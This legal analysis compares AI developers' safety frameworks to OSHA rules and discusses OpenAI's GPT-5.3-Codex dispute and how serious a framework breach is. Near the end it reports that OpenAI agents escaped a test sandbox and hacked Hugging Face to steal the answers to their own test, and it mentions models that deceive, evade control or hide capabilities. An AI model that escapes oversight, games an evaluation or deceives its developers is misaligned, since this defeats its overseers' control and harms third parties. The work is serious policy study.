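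The proposal has moved slowly. Comments closed on November 1, 2025, according to OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking*. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* listed it for a public hearing in August 2026, but it was not on the final schedule. In *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA’s Proposed Deregulatory Rules*, OSHA head David Keeling (2026) announced four hearings for that month, on respirators, ladders, chemicals and safety colors. So the *SeaWorld* majority's reading still stood that summer.

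### How chemical plants write and follow their own rules

The general duty clause covers gaps between rules. AI frameworks have a closer parallel in OSHA's process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, which applies to plants that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals, such as chlorine. These plants differ too much for OSHA to write operating instructions for each one. The standard instead requires each employer to analyze what could go wrong in its own process, to "develop and implement" written operating procedures, and to do the same for procedures for maintaining its equipment.

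A company could satisfy those duties with lax procedures, so the standard adds a minimum. The employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices," and its inspections and tests must follow them too. Many of these practices come from the published codes of engineering societies and trade associations. In a May 2016 memo to its inspectors, OSHA also accepted a company's internal standards as a possible source. Private standards have more force here than under the general duty clause, because OSHA wrote the reference to accepted practice into a binding rule.

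A company that breaks an internal rule stricter than the industry's can violate one of the two duties without violating the other. Suppose accepted practice is to inspect a certain kind of pipe every five years, but a refinery's manual requires an inspection every year, and the refinery goes three years without one. It has stayed within accepted practice, so it probably has not violated the duty to follow good engineering practice. But it has not implemented its own written procedure, which the standard separately requires.

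The refinery's reason for adopting the stricter rule also matters, because the standard requires more frequent inspections where a plant's operating experience shows they are necessary. If the refinery chose yearly inspections because its pipes were corroding unusually fast, five years was never an acceptable interval for that plant. If it chose them only out of extra caution, the case against it is weaker and rests solely on its failure to follow its own procedure.

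California's AI act contains only half of this arrangement. It requires developers to "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, which resembles the duty to implement written procedures, but it has no equivalent of the duty to meet accepted practice. A developer need only describe how it takes industry standards into account.

### What AI developers already recognize

If a legislature gave AI developers a general duty modeled on OSHA's, recognition of the hazard would often be the easiest element to prove. A safety framework is a company document that names specific hazards, which is just what OSHA's inspectors look for. For instance, if OpenAI's own tests showed that a model had reached its High threshold for biology and chemistry, the company could hardly deny that it recognized the danger. Its framework would be evidence of recognition, as SeaWorld's rules about Tilikum were.

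Industry recognition would matter most for a company whose framework left out a danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat help with biological weapons as a risk that calls for special safeguards, and an enforcer could use their frameworks as evidence against a rival that ignored that risk. But OSHA prefers evidence from similar operations, so a rival that sells narrow tools to businesses could object that its products have little in common with a general-purpose chatbot.

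The law itself is further evidence. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers models that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. OSHA accepts a state law as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard if the state enforces the law against that industry, though it advises inspectors to find corroboration. There would be less corroboration for dangers that fewer frameworks address.

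Finding an accepted level of protection is harder than finding a recognized danger. In METR's comparison, thresholds, testing schedules and conditions for halting a release each appear in nine of the twelve frameworks. That is probably enough to support a minimum procedure in which developers decide in advance what level of danger is too high, test for it before release, and hold the model back if the safeguards aren't ready. Only seven frameworks commit developers to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, so an enforcer would need expert evidence to show that a less thorough test fell below accepted practice.

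The frameworks help much less in deciding how good the safeguards have to be. Two companies can both promise "appropriate" protection and mean very different things. A chemical engineer can look up the required thickness of a pressure vessel's wall in a published code, but AI developers have no comparable figure for how often a safeguard may fail. A law that simply copied the chemical-plant standard would therefore set minimum procedures but leave the required strength of the safeguards largely open.

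Counting frameworks to set a minimum has other weaknesses. A framework records what a company promised, and the company's actual practice may be better or worse. Companies can also revise their promises. If several weakened the same commitment in one year, an enforcer relying on the count would have to accept a lower minimum even though the models were no less dangerous. *SeaWorld* suggests a partial answer, since industry practice did not protect a company whose own incident reports showed the practice was failing.

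### What a general duty would add

A general duty would cover a developer that had promised too little. An enforcer could ask whether any company, whatever its framework said, had left in place a recognized danger that it could feasibly have reduced.

The ban on unreasonably risky models that New York dropped from the RAISE Act would have worked in much the same way. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised in their own frameworks.

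A developer that follows a framework it knows to be inadequate is a harder case. OSHA faces this problem when one of its own standards is too weak. It normally cannot use the general duty clause to demand more than a standard requires, but it makes an exception if the employer actually knew that the standard did not protect its workers. Suppose the legal limit for a chemical is 15 parts per million, but experts recommend no more than 3. OSHA can consider citing an employer for an exposure of 10 only if that level is likely to cause death or serious harm and the employer knows that the legal limit is inadequate.

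Legislators could apply the same exception to AI. Compliance with a published framework would normally protect a developer, but not if its own tests or incident reports had shown it that the framework missed a serious danger.

Other parts of OSHA's clause would need more change. It protects only the cited employer's own workers, while most people threatened by a dangerous AI model have no connection to the developer. Many of the feared harms would also come through a third person, such as a criminal who misuses the model. In *SeaWorld*, Rogers distinguished the whales from the violent tenants in an earlier case, whom the apartment building's management company could not control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has more control than that company did, because it can monitor use and cut off customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control,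 so an enforcer would have to focus on the decision to publish.

Feasibility would be the most contested element. For some dangers, the only effective precaution may be to delay or withhold a model. A developer could borrow Kavanaugh's argument and say that a model's abilities are the product, so an order to withhold the model is an order to leave the business. The majority's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because SeaWorld had suspended its deep-water shows several times, which helped to prove that it could operate without them. Most large developers have said when they would halt a release, and an enforcer could similarly cite those commitments as evidence that waiting is feasible. The enforcer's argument is stronger for a delay of a few months than for a permanent ban, which would look more like closing the plant in *Pelron*.

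A general duty would also be harder to enforce than a promise. The state can prove a broken promise by showing what the company committed to and that it did something else. To prove a breach of a general duty, it would need experts on the danger and the remedy, and a judge would have to choose between them with little settled practice to go on. The penalty may also be smaller without a specific rule. In *SeaWorld*, the trial judge cut the penalty by 90 percent when he reduced the violation from willful to serious, noting, among other facts, that OSHA had no specific standard for such work. A developer that broke a clear rule in its own framework would find it harder to claim that it did not know what was required.

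## Reading the framework and proving the breach

A specific promise is easier to enforce than a general duty, but only if the state can show what the company promised. In February 2026, about five weeks after California's AI safety act took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog group accused the company of omitting safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

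A judge deciding that dispute would need rules for interpreting a document written by the defendant. They would also need evidence of what happened inside OpenAI, because the disputed safeguards concern the company's own use of its models.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, the company was not certain that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three main cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and chose the higher rating as a precaution.

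Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High rating leads to a list of safeguards. The entry for cybersecurity has three columns, condensed here:

| Column | High cybersecurity capability |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Risk | Cyberattacks could grow in number and scale. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could also undermine its management of all other risks |
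| Safeguards | Security controls, protection against misuse, help for cyber defenders, and safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

The words about autonomy appear in the risk column but not in the safeguards column. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, therefore argued that the High cybersecurity rating alone required the misalignment safeguards. These protect against a model that works against its developer, for instance by sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

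OpenAI had already given its own reading in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to accomplish something like a cyberattack by carrying out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

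Other parts of the framework support each side. The framework lists five claims that can show a model meets the misalignment standard, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. That claim would have little use if the standard applied only to autonomous models. But a second table calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category, and this rule would add little for cybersecurity if High cyber capability alone already triggered the safeguards. It would still matter for biology, where the first table does not mention misalignment. The Midas Project's reading is therefore the better one, because it gives both provisions a purpose.

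That reading isn't the only reasonable one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, but called the framework "unclear" about the role of autonomy. The reviewer was a harsh critic of OpenAI and had no release to defend, so the review is better evidence that the framework is ambiguous than the company's own note is.

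### Who has to prove autonomy

The choice of reading would also affect who bore the burden of proof. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were sufficient, which it could have done by demonstrating that the model lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the duty never arose unless the model had long-range autonomy, so the state would probably have to prove that the model had it.

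That would be hard, because OpenAI itself had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on the current version, up from 64 percent for its predecessor, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Without a threshold, neither score shows whether the model was autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result, including the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework.

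Some evidence weighed against OpenAI's conclusion. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to OpenAI's system card, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. This makes the company's conclusion less secure, although working for a long time on a task that experts have set up is not the same as planning and carrying out an attack alone.

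Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, noticed that OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability when it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy when it could not rule that out either. The framework leaves such judgments to the company, so the inconsistency is not in itself a breach. Still, a judge could reasonably ask why uncertainty led to caution in only one case.

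OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It admitted that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report," the document its framework uses to show that safeguards are sufficient. It added that the monitoring suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment. If the safeguards were mandatory, as they are on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have had to defend itself with that evidence or with its weak evidence about autonomy.

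Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, disputed the claim of ambiguity, writing that, based on the relevant documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

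### What has happened since

No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had followed by early December 2026. Later events have nonetheless changed the argument.

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. They reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). If he is right, the framework required misalignment safeguards for that model even on OpenAI's reading. This doesn't show that the weaker model released in February was autonomous, but it may give an enforcer a case that doesn't depend on the disputed wording.

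The framework's wording also left unclear whether the models in the attack had reached Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached this threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach it is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had reached Critical, but he acknowledged that this phrase left room for dispute, since the flaws they exploited may not have been the most severe.

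It became less clear which document was legally binding. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described it as the policy that California's act requires. Nolan's July article described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. OpenAI had defended its compliance with the act in February, and in the statements Nolan quoted it did not deny that the Preparedness Framework was binding. An enforcer bringing the February case would still have to establish that the Preparedness Framework was binding.

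Anthropic also has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate, less detailed compliance framework that it published just before the act took effect. Gallagher wrote in the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A company that separates its commitments this way can keep making detailed promises to the public while limiting what the state can enforce.

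In September, The Midas Project made its next allegations, based on OpenAI's new document. The company had promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. Forlini found no such ratings in the system cards for three releases between June and September. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

These allegations should be easier to test than the one from February. If OpenAI never assigned the ratings, it broke its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of its public reports, it may instead have broken the act's requirement that large developers publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their frameworks and the results. The company could still argue that its system cards met that requirement in another form or that it had a lawful reason to redact the ratings.

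The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies, but the caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not the AI safety act. The unfair competition statute covers unlawful business practices generally, so a breach of the safety act could still become relevant. However, a court could decide the whole case without ruling on what a safety framework means.

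### Fair notice for the company that wrote the rule

In a penalty case over unclear text, OpenAI's natural defense would be fair notice, the principle that the government should not punish someone for breaking a rule they could not have understood. In *Diamond Roofing v. OSHRC* (1976), a leading case from workplace safety, OSHA had cited roofing companies for leaving the edges of flat roofs unguarded, under a standard for open-sided floors. A federal appeals court rejected the citations because an employer reading a rule about floors would not know that it included roofs. The court wrote that a regulation cannot mean "what an agency intended but did not adequately express."

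*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) shows that a company can win on fair notice even if the government's reading of the rule is permissible. General Electric was disposing of electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. It rinsed the transformers with a solvent and then distilled the solvent for reuse. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought its rules prohibited the distilling step and fined the company $25,000. The appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation but threw out the finding of liability and the fine. It held that a company could be held liable only if it could identify its duties with "ascertainable certainty" by reading the rules and the agency's public statements in good faith, and even the EPA's own offices had disagreed about the distilling step.

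The two cases protect a company from unclear language that the government wrote, but OpenAI wrote its own framework. It knew what it had meant, could ask the people who drafted the table, and could revise the text without anyone's permission. A roofing company could do none of this with an OSHA standard. The quotation from *Diamond Roofing* even supports the case against OpenAI, because OpenAI is asking a court to honor an intention that it did not adequately express.

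In contract law, if other methods leave a document unclear, a court may read it against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly. Policyholders often benefit from this rule in disputes with insurers. Applying the rule to the Preparedness Framework would favor the Midas Project's reading.

OpenAI would have some good replies. It wrote the disputed passage in April 2025, five months before the act became law, so it was drafting a voluntary policy rather than a rule with penalties attached. It knew what it meant by the passage, but fair notice depends on whether it could have predicted the interpretation that the state later enforced, and it had no way to know how a judge would read the passage. Courts also traditionally resolve serious doubts about penal laws in favor of the person facing the penalty, which is the opposite of the contract rule.

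Reading every doubtful phrase against its author could also discourage developers from making strong commitments. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken the act, but he worried that the law was punishing it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. If courts read frameworks this way, a cautious lawyer would delete doubtful phrases or replace "require" with "may consider," which would make the framework clearer but its commitments weaker.

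The reply about timing is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had more than three months between the act's signing and its effective date to reread its framework. It also had reason to expect that the cybersecurity row would soon apply. In November 2025, it wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future." A company that notices two plausible readings of its framework can follow the stricter one or fix the text, and either would cost less than a lawsuit.

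A court could decide what the framework means separately from what penalty to impose. It could adopt the reading that best fits the text, resolve any remaining doubt against the company as its author, and order the company to follow that reading from then on. If the company had read the passage honestly and reasonably, the court could reduce or waive the penalty because of the ambiguity. Whether such a misreading rules out willfulness is a separate question. The company would get some of the protection available under *General Electric* but could not benefit indefinitely from its own bad drafting.

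Numerical thresholds would prevent some of these disputes, but companies could still dispute which models a threshold covers. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

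### Past practice and late clarifications

A company's conduct can also show what its words meant. Suppose OpenAI had released three earlier models with High cyber capability and low autonomy, all with misalignment safeguards. It could hardly claim afterward that it had never considered those safeguards mandatory. If it had consistently released such models without the safeguards and explained why, its reading of the framework would look more sincere.

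GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model in its class, so there was no such history. A judge would have to look for indirect evidence, such as drafts of the table, minutes of the Safety Advisory Group and staff plans for the first High cyber model. The statement that OpenAI had "recently realized" the ambiguity would be a useful place to start. An investigator could ask when someone at the company noticed it, and whether staff had until then assumed that the safeguards were mandatory.

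OpenAI's later conduct is also evidence of what it meant. If it intended to require misalignment safeguards for models with both abilities, it should have applied them once it had such a model. Doing so would support its February explanation. The explanation would look more like an excuse if OpenAI knew that a later model had both abilities and still left the safeguards out.

How much weight a clarification carries should depend on when it was written. A statement published months before a model is ready is good evidence of what the company intended, because the company does not yet know which reading will be convenient. OpenAI's explanation deserves less weight because it appeared in the release document, when the stricter reading would have meant delaying the model or admitting a breach. A clarification written after a complaint deserves even less, unless earlier records support it.

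In workplace law, a late interpretation can count against the agency that wrote the standard, for a similar reason. In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court told courts to defer to OSHA's reasonable readings of its own standards, including readings in a citation. But it warned that announcing an interpretation for the first time in a citation may bear on whether the employer had adequate notice. A late interpretation should also count against a developer that wrote its own framework.

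A late clarification may also change the framework, and California's act requires developers to publish and justify any material change. OpenAI did not need to publish a new version if its note merely explained what the framework had always required. But if the note removed a safeguard, a paragraph deep in a system card may not have satisfied the act. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

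The distinction matters even though OpenAI could probably have weakened the rule openly and released the same model without breaching its framework. An open change tells the public that a protection is gone and requires the company to defend the decision. If a court accepted every late clarification, a developer could drop a protection without telling the public or defending the decision.

### How anyone outside would know

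The Midas Project could make its February accusation only because OpenAI's system card disclosed the High rating, the lack of a robust autonomy test and the limits of the monitoring. A less candid company might have left outsiders with nothing to compare against its framework.

California's act requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an enforcer could use it long after the release.

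Public reports are much less help with risks from models used inside the company. Legislators removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure when they narrowed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential. The misalignment safeguards in the February dispute applied to large-scale internal deployment, so a watchdog cannot see the records most likely to settle the dispute.

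Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. The July 2025 version of the bill counted any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury, or financial or property damage, but the enacted law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which models stole test answers, might not qualify under that provision. It might qualify under another, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

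Employees can fill some of these gaps. The act protects workers responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. A software engineer outside the safety team does not get these protections, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of any statute, and a developer's breach of its framework would be one.

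OpenAI's rules could make an insider's report fairly precise. In its framework, OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of test results and recommendations. So an employee might be able to tell the attorney general exactly which Safeguards Report was missing.

Outside evaluators have weaker protection. The July bill would have barred developers from using contracts to keep firms that help them assess catastrophic risk from going to the attorney general, but legislators later removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access and has signed a confidentiality agreement may have good reason to stay quiet about a suspected breach.

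A developer that lets an outside group examine its internal data may still redact the most informative evidence from the group's public report, on the grounds that the evidence could help competitors. That concern may be legitimate, but readers would have to take the group's conclusion on trust, and a court could not base a penalty on evidence that neither side would show it.

An audit required by law would put the evaluator in a stronger position. California's July bill would have made large developers hire independent auditors each year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditors would also have had to report any passage that was too unclear for them to judge compliance. That requirement would have been especially useful in the February dispute, because once an auditor had told OpenAI that the cybersecurity row was ambiguous, the company could no longer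 have said that it had only recently noticed the problem. A fair notice defense would then have been much weaker for any later release.

Legislators dropped the audits before passing the bill, but Illinois has since adopted a similar idea. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits will not help much if the framework is vague or undemanding. Gallagher predicted that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic was following its compliance framework, because the document was designed to be easy to satisfy.

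Until those audits begin, a state that suspects a breach may have to demand the records itself. Before suing OpenAI, California's attorney general served it with an investigative subpoena, as reported in Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have a different account of what it provided. An OSHA inspector who doubts an employer's records can visit the site, with a warrant if necessary, and interview workers in private. California's AI safety act created no inspectors, so the attorney general must build a case largely from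 documents the developer holds.

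## Deciding whether a breach is serious

Once the state has proved that a developer broke its framework, a judge has to decide how bad the breach was. Workplace law starts with the harm a violation could cause. OSHA's manual gives inspectors four steps for deciding whether a violation is serious, and inspectors can often complete these steps for an ordinary hazard with a few photographs and interviews. If the same steps were applied to AI unchanged, almost every breach could count as serious, because safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes.

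### OSHA's four steps

The inspector identifies the kind of accident or exposure that the broken rule exists to prevent, and then the worst injury or illness that could reasonably result. The third step is to ask whether that injury amounts to death or serious physical harm. The last is to ask whether the employer knew of the dangerous condition or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. OSHA illustrates the first three steps with these two hazards:

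| Step | Unguarded edge 30 feet up | Debris on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Type of exposure | A fall to the ground | Tripping |
| Worst injury reasonably expected | Death, broken bones or a concussion | Scrapes or bruises |
| Death or serious physical harm? | Yes | Probably not |
| Class, if the employer knew or could have known | Serious | Other-than-serious |

The inspector looks for the worst injury that is reasonably predictable. Someone who trips on debris could hit their head and die, but that is not predictable enough to count. If the debris contains broken glass, a worker who trips could need stitches, and the violation becomes serious. The bar for serious physical harm is fairly low. OSHA's list includes simple fractures and sprains as well as amputations and cancer.

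None of the four steps involves estimating how likely the accident is. The statute defines a serious violation as one with a "substantial probability that death or serious physical harm could result," and OSHA applies that phrase only to the harm a fall would cause, not to the chance of a fall. The violation is in the same class whether a crew spends five minutes near the edge or works there all week. The difference matters only when OSHA sets the penalty.

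This rule makes classification easier, because an employer can't avoid a serious classification by pointing to years without an accident. But OSHA cites a hazard only if it can document that employees were exposed to it, or had access to it and so could have been exposed.

### What the employer could have known

An employer has actual knowledge of a hazard if, for example, a manager saw it, a worker reported it, or the company knew it had already injured someone. Without such evidence, OSHA can rely on constructive knowledge, which means the employer would have found the hazard with reasonable diligence. Inspectors look for signs that the hazard was in plain view or lasted more than a brief time, or that the employer failed to inspect regularly or to train and supervise its workers.

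A supervisor's knowledge usually counts as the company's. If the company argues that the supervisor's misconduct was an isolated event, OSHA checks whether the supervisor broke an established rule and how well the company had taught and enforced it.

These tests carry over to AI quite well. Suppose a developer promises to run a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and a software error turns it off. The company may have had no reasonable chance to notice if the filter was off for ten minutes, but routine checks should have found the problem if it was off for three months. Similarly, a developer that ran every test it promised, and ran them well, might have had no way to know about an ability that the tests missed, but a developer that skipped the tests could not make that argument.

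Reasonable diligence is harder to define when the field has no settled practice. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through written instructions. A developer that does the same could argue that it was as careful as its competitors. That argument would be weaker if its own staff had asked for better monitoring, just as SeaWorld's compliance with industry practice did not outweigh its own incident reports.

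### Why almost every AI breach could be serious

If enforcers judge a breach by the worst harm the safety rules are meant to prevent, every breach could count as serious, and the category would no longer help a judge tell breaches apart. California's law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a developer publishes a required safety report a week late. An enforcer could reason that the report is meant to help outsiders spot dangerous models, that a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, and that the late report is therefore a serious violation. The same reasoning would apply to a missed safety committee meeting.

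A sensible judge would reject the argument that a late report is a serious breach, for the same reason that OSHA doesn't treat ordinary debris as deadly. The argument would be harder to reject for a breach involving a test or a safeguard, because the developer treats the danger as real in its own framework.

A further problem is deciding what counts as the accident. In the workplace example it is the fall, which leads almost directly to the injury. But a missing safeguard leads to a biological attack only if a malicious person uses the model, gets help that they could not have found elsewhere, obtains the materials and carries out the attack. The most likely result of a request for help is no harm at all, while the result of a successful attack is mass death. An enforcer who followed OSHA's rule and ignored the chance of an accident could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on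 which of these events they treated as the accident.

OSHA's test would be too narrow for AI in one respect, because it counts only physical harm. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion in financial records without hurting anyone would not qualify as serious. An AI version of the test should include large financial losses, as California's definition of catastrophic risk already does.

### Three ways to repair the test

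One fix is to use the test in California's dropped penalty tiers, which was whether the violation created a material risk of harm. A late report would rarely create one. But this test makes the classification depend on the chance of harm, which OSHA avoids. The state would have to show that an unprecedented kind of disaster was reasonably likely, often using evidence that the developer held.

A developer could benefit from skipping a required test, because nobody would have the result that might have shown the danger. Legislators could prevent this by presuming a material risk whenever a required test is missing and letting the developer rebut the presumption by testing the same model later.

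The statute would also need careful wording. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a catastrophic risk in the July 2025 version of SB 53 was by definition a "foreseeable and material risk." An enforcer might therefore argue that breaking any commitment about catastrophic risk involves a material risk. The better reading is that the violation itself must create the risk, and a clear statute would make this explicit.

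Another approach is to ask whether the broken commitment was a direct barrier between the model and the harm. Commitments to filter out misuse, secure the model's weights or withhold a dangerous model count as direct barriers, but a commitment to publish a summary of test results does not. This approach builds on OSHA's first step, which is to identify the kind of accident a rule exists to prevent, and it doesn't require estimating the odds of an attack.

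Skipped evaluations are difficult to classify. An evaluation doesn't block anything by itself, but a developer that skips one may never learn that it needs a safeguard. An evaluation should count as part of the barrier if the framework makes a release, or the next stage of training, depend on the result.

Developers would also argue that a missing safeguard did not matter because another one was working. Employers make a similar argument to OSHA about protective equipment. If a standard requires both ventilation and respirators, providing respirators does not excuse an employer from installing ventilation. A backup may make harm less likely, but under OSHA's approach that affects the amount of the penalty, not the class of the violation.

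The simplest fix is to class breaches involving documents lower than breaches involving safeguards. OSHA already has a separate citation policy for paperwork and written programs. It also gives some weight to a report's purpose. Employers must report deaths and certain injuries within 8 or 24 hours, but there is no reporting violation if OSHA's area director learns of the incident from someone else before the deadline.

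This division between paperwork and safeguards is hard to apply because some paperwork protects people. Promptly reporting that a developer has lost control of an agent, for example, could give other companies time to defend themselves. Tests are also hard to classify. If the law treated them as paperwork, a developer could skip its most important evaluation and commit only a lower-class violation. If it treated them as safeguards, finishing a routine evaluation a day late would count as a serious violation.

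### Four breaches compared

The table compares the repairs on specific cases. It assumes that each developer had a binding duty and knew, or could have known, that it was breaking that duty.

| Breach | Material risk | Direct barrier | Paperwork or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report published weeks late | Not serious | Not serious | Not serious |
| Evaluations finished three days late | Not serious if the model was far from every threshold | Serious only if the developer went ahead without the results | Depends on how the law treats tests |
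| Outside evaluation skipped | Hard to prove either way | Serious if the release depended on it | Depends on how the law treats tests |
| Required safeguards missing at release | Serious if the state can prove the risk | Serious | Serious |

The first row resembles Google's public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published its report on the model's safety. California's act was not yet in force, but the case is a useful example because all three tests give the same answer. That answer would change if the delay had concealed a test result showing that the model needed more protection. The missing protection would then be the serious breach, and because OSHA classifies a group of related violations by the worst one, the whole group would be serious.

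OpenAI's missing risk ratings, which Forlini reported in September 2026, show why an enforcer has to find out what happened before classifying a breach. Leaving existing ratings out of a public report would probably be a paperwork breach, but never assigning them could be a serious one if the release depended on them.

The second row comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk. That is a reasonable basis for a low classification, although a court should not simply accept a developer's own estimate. Under the direct-barrier test, the court would check whether Anthropic released or scaled up a model before it had the results, which is easier to verify than the level of risk.

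The two tests differ most clearly when a developer skips an outside evaluation. Suppose a framework says that the developer will not release a model until an independent group has tested whether it can help with biological weapons. The developer runs its own tests, finds nothing alarming and releases the model without the outside evaluation. Under the material-risk test, the developer could use its own results to argue that there was no danger, even though the outside evaluation was meant to check those results. Under the direct-barrier test, the breach is serious because the developer had promised not to release the model without that check.

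The case would be weaker if the framework only said that the developer "may" consult outside groups, or if the group had tested the model but had less time than planned. The July version of SB 53 would have helped with the second problem by requiring developers to disclose how much access outside evaluators had before release, how long they had it, and what limits they faced on reporting their findings.

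The last row would cover the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex if a court accepted the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework. The missing safeguards would have been a barrier between OpenAI's own systems and a model that might act against the company, so the breach would be serious under the direct-barrier test. OpenAI could still argue that the model was unlikely to misbehave, and a judge could reduce the penalty if the evidence supported that.

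The direct-barrier test therefore works best of the three. It keeps late reports out of the serious class without making the state prove how likely an unprecedented disaster was. A law that adopted the test would still need to list the documents that other people rely on to protect themselves, such as urgent incident reports.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented AI accident so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, which ran partly on an unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to have no connection to the internet. OpenAI had also turned off filters that its public products use to stop models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, according to a letter it received from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and fourteen other states.

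The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own test. The California Attorney General's Office alleged in its complaint that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions. The agents also used another company's infrastructure and got into accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

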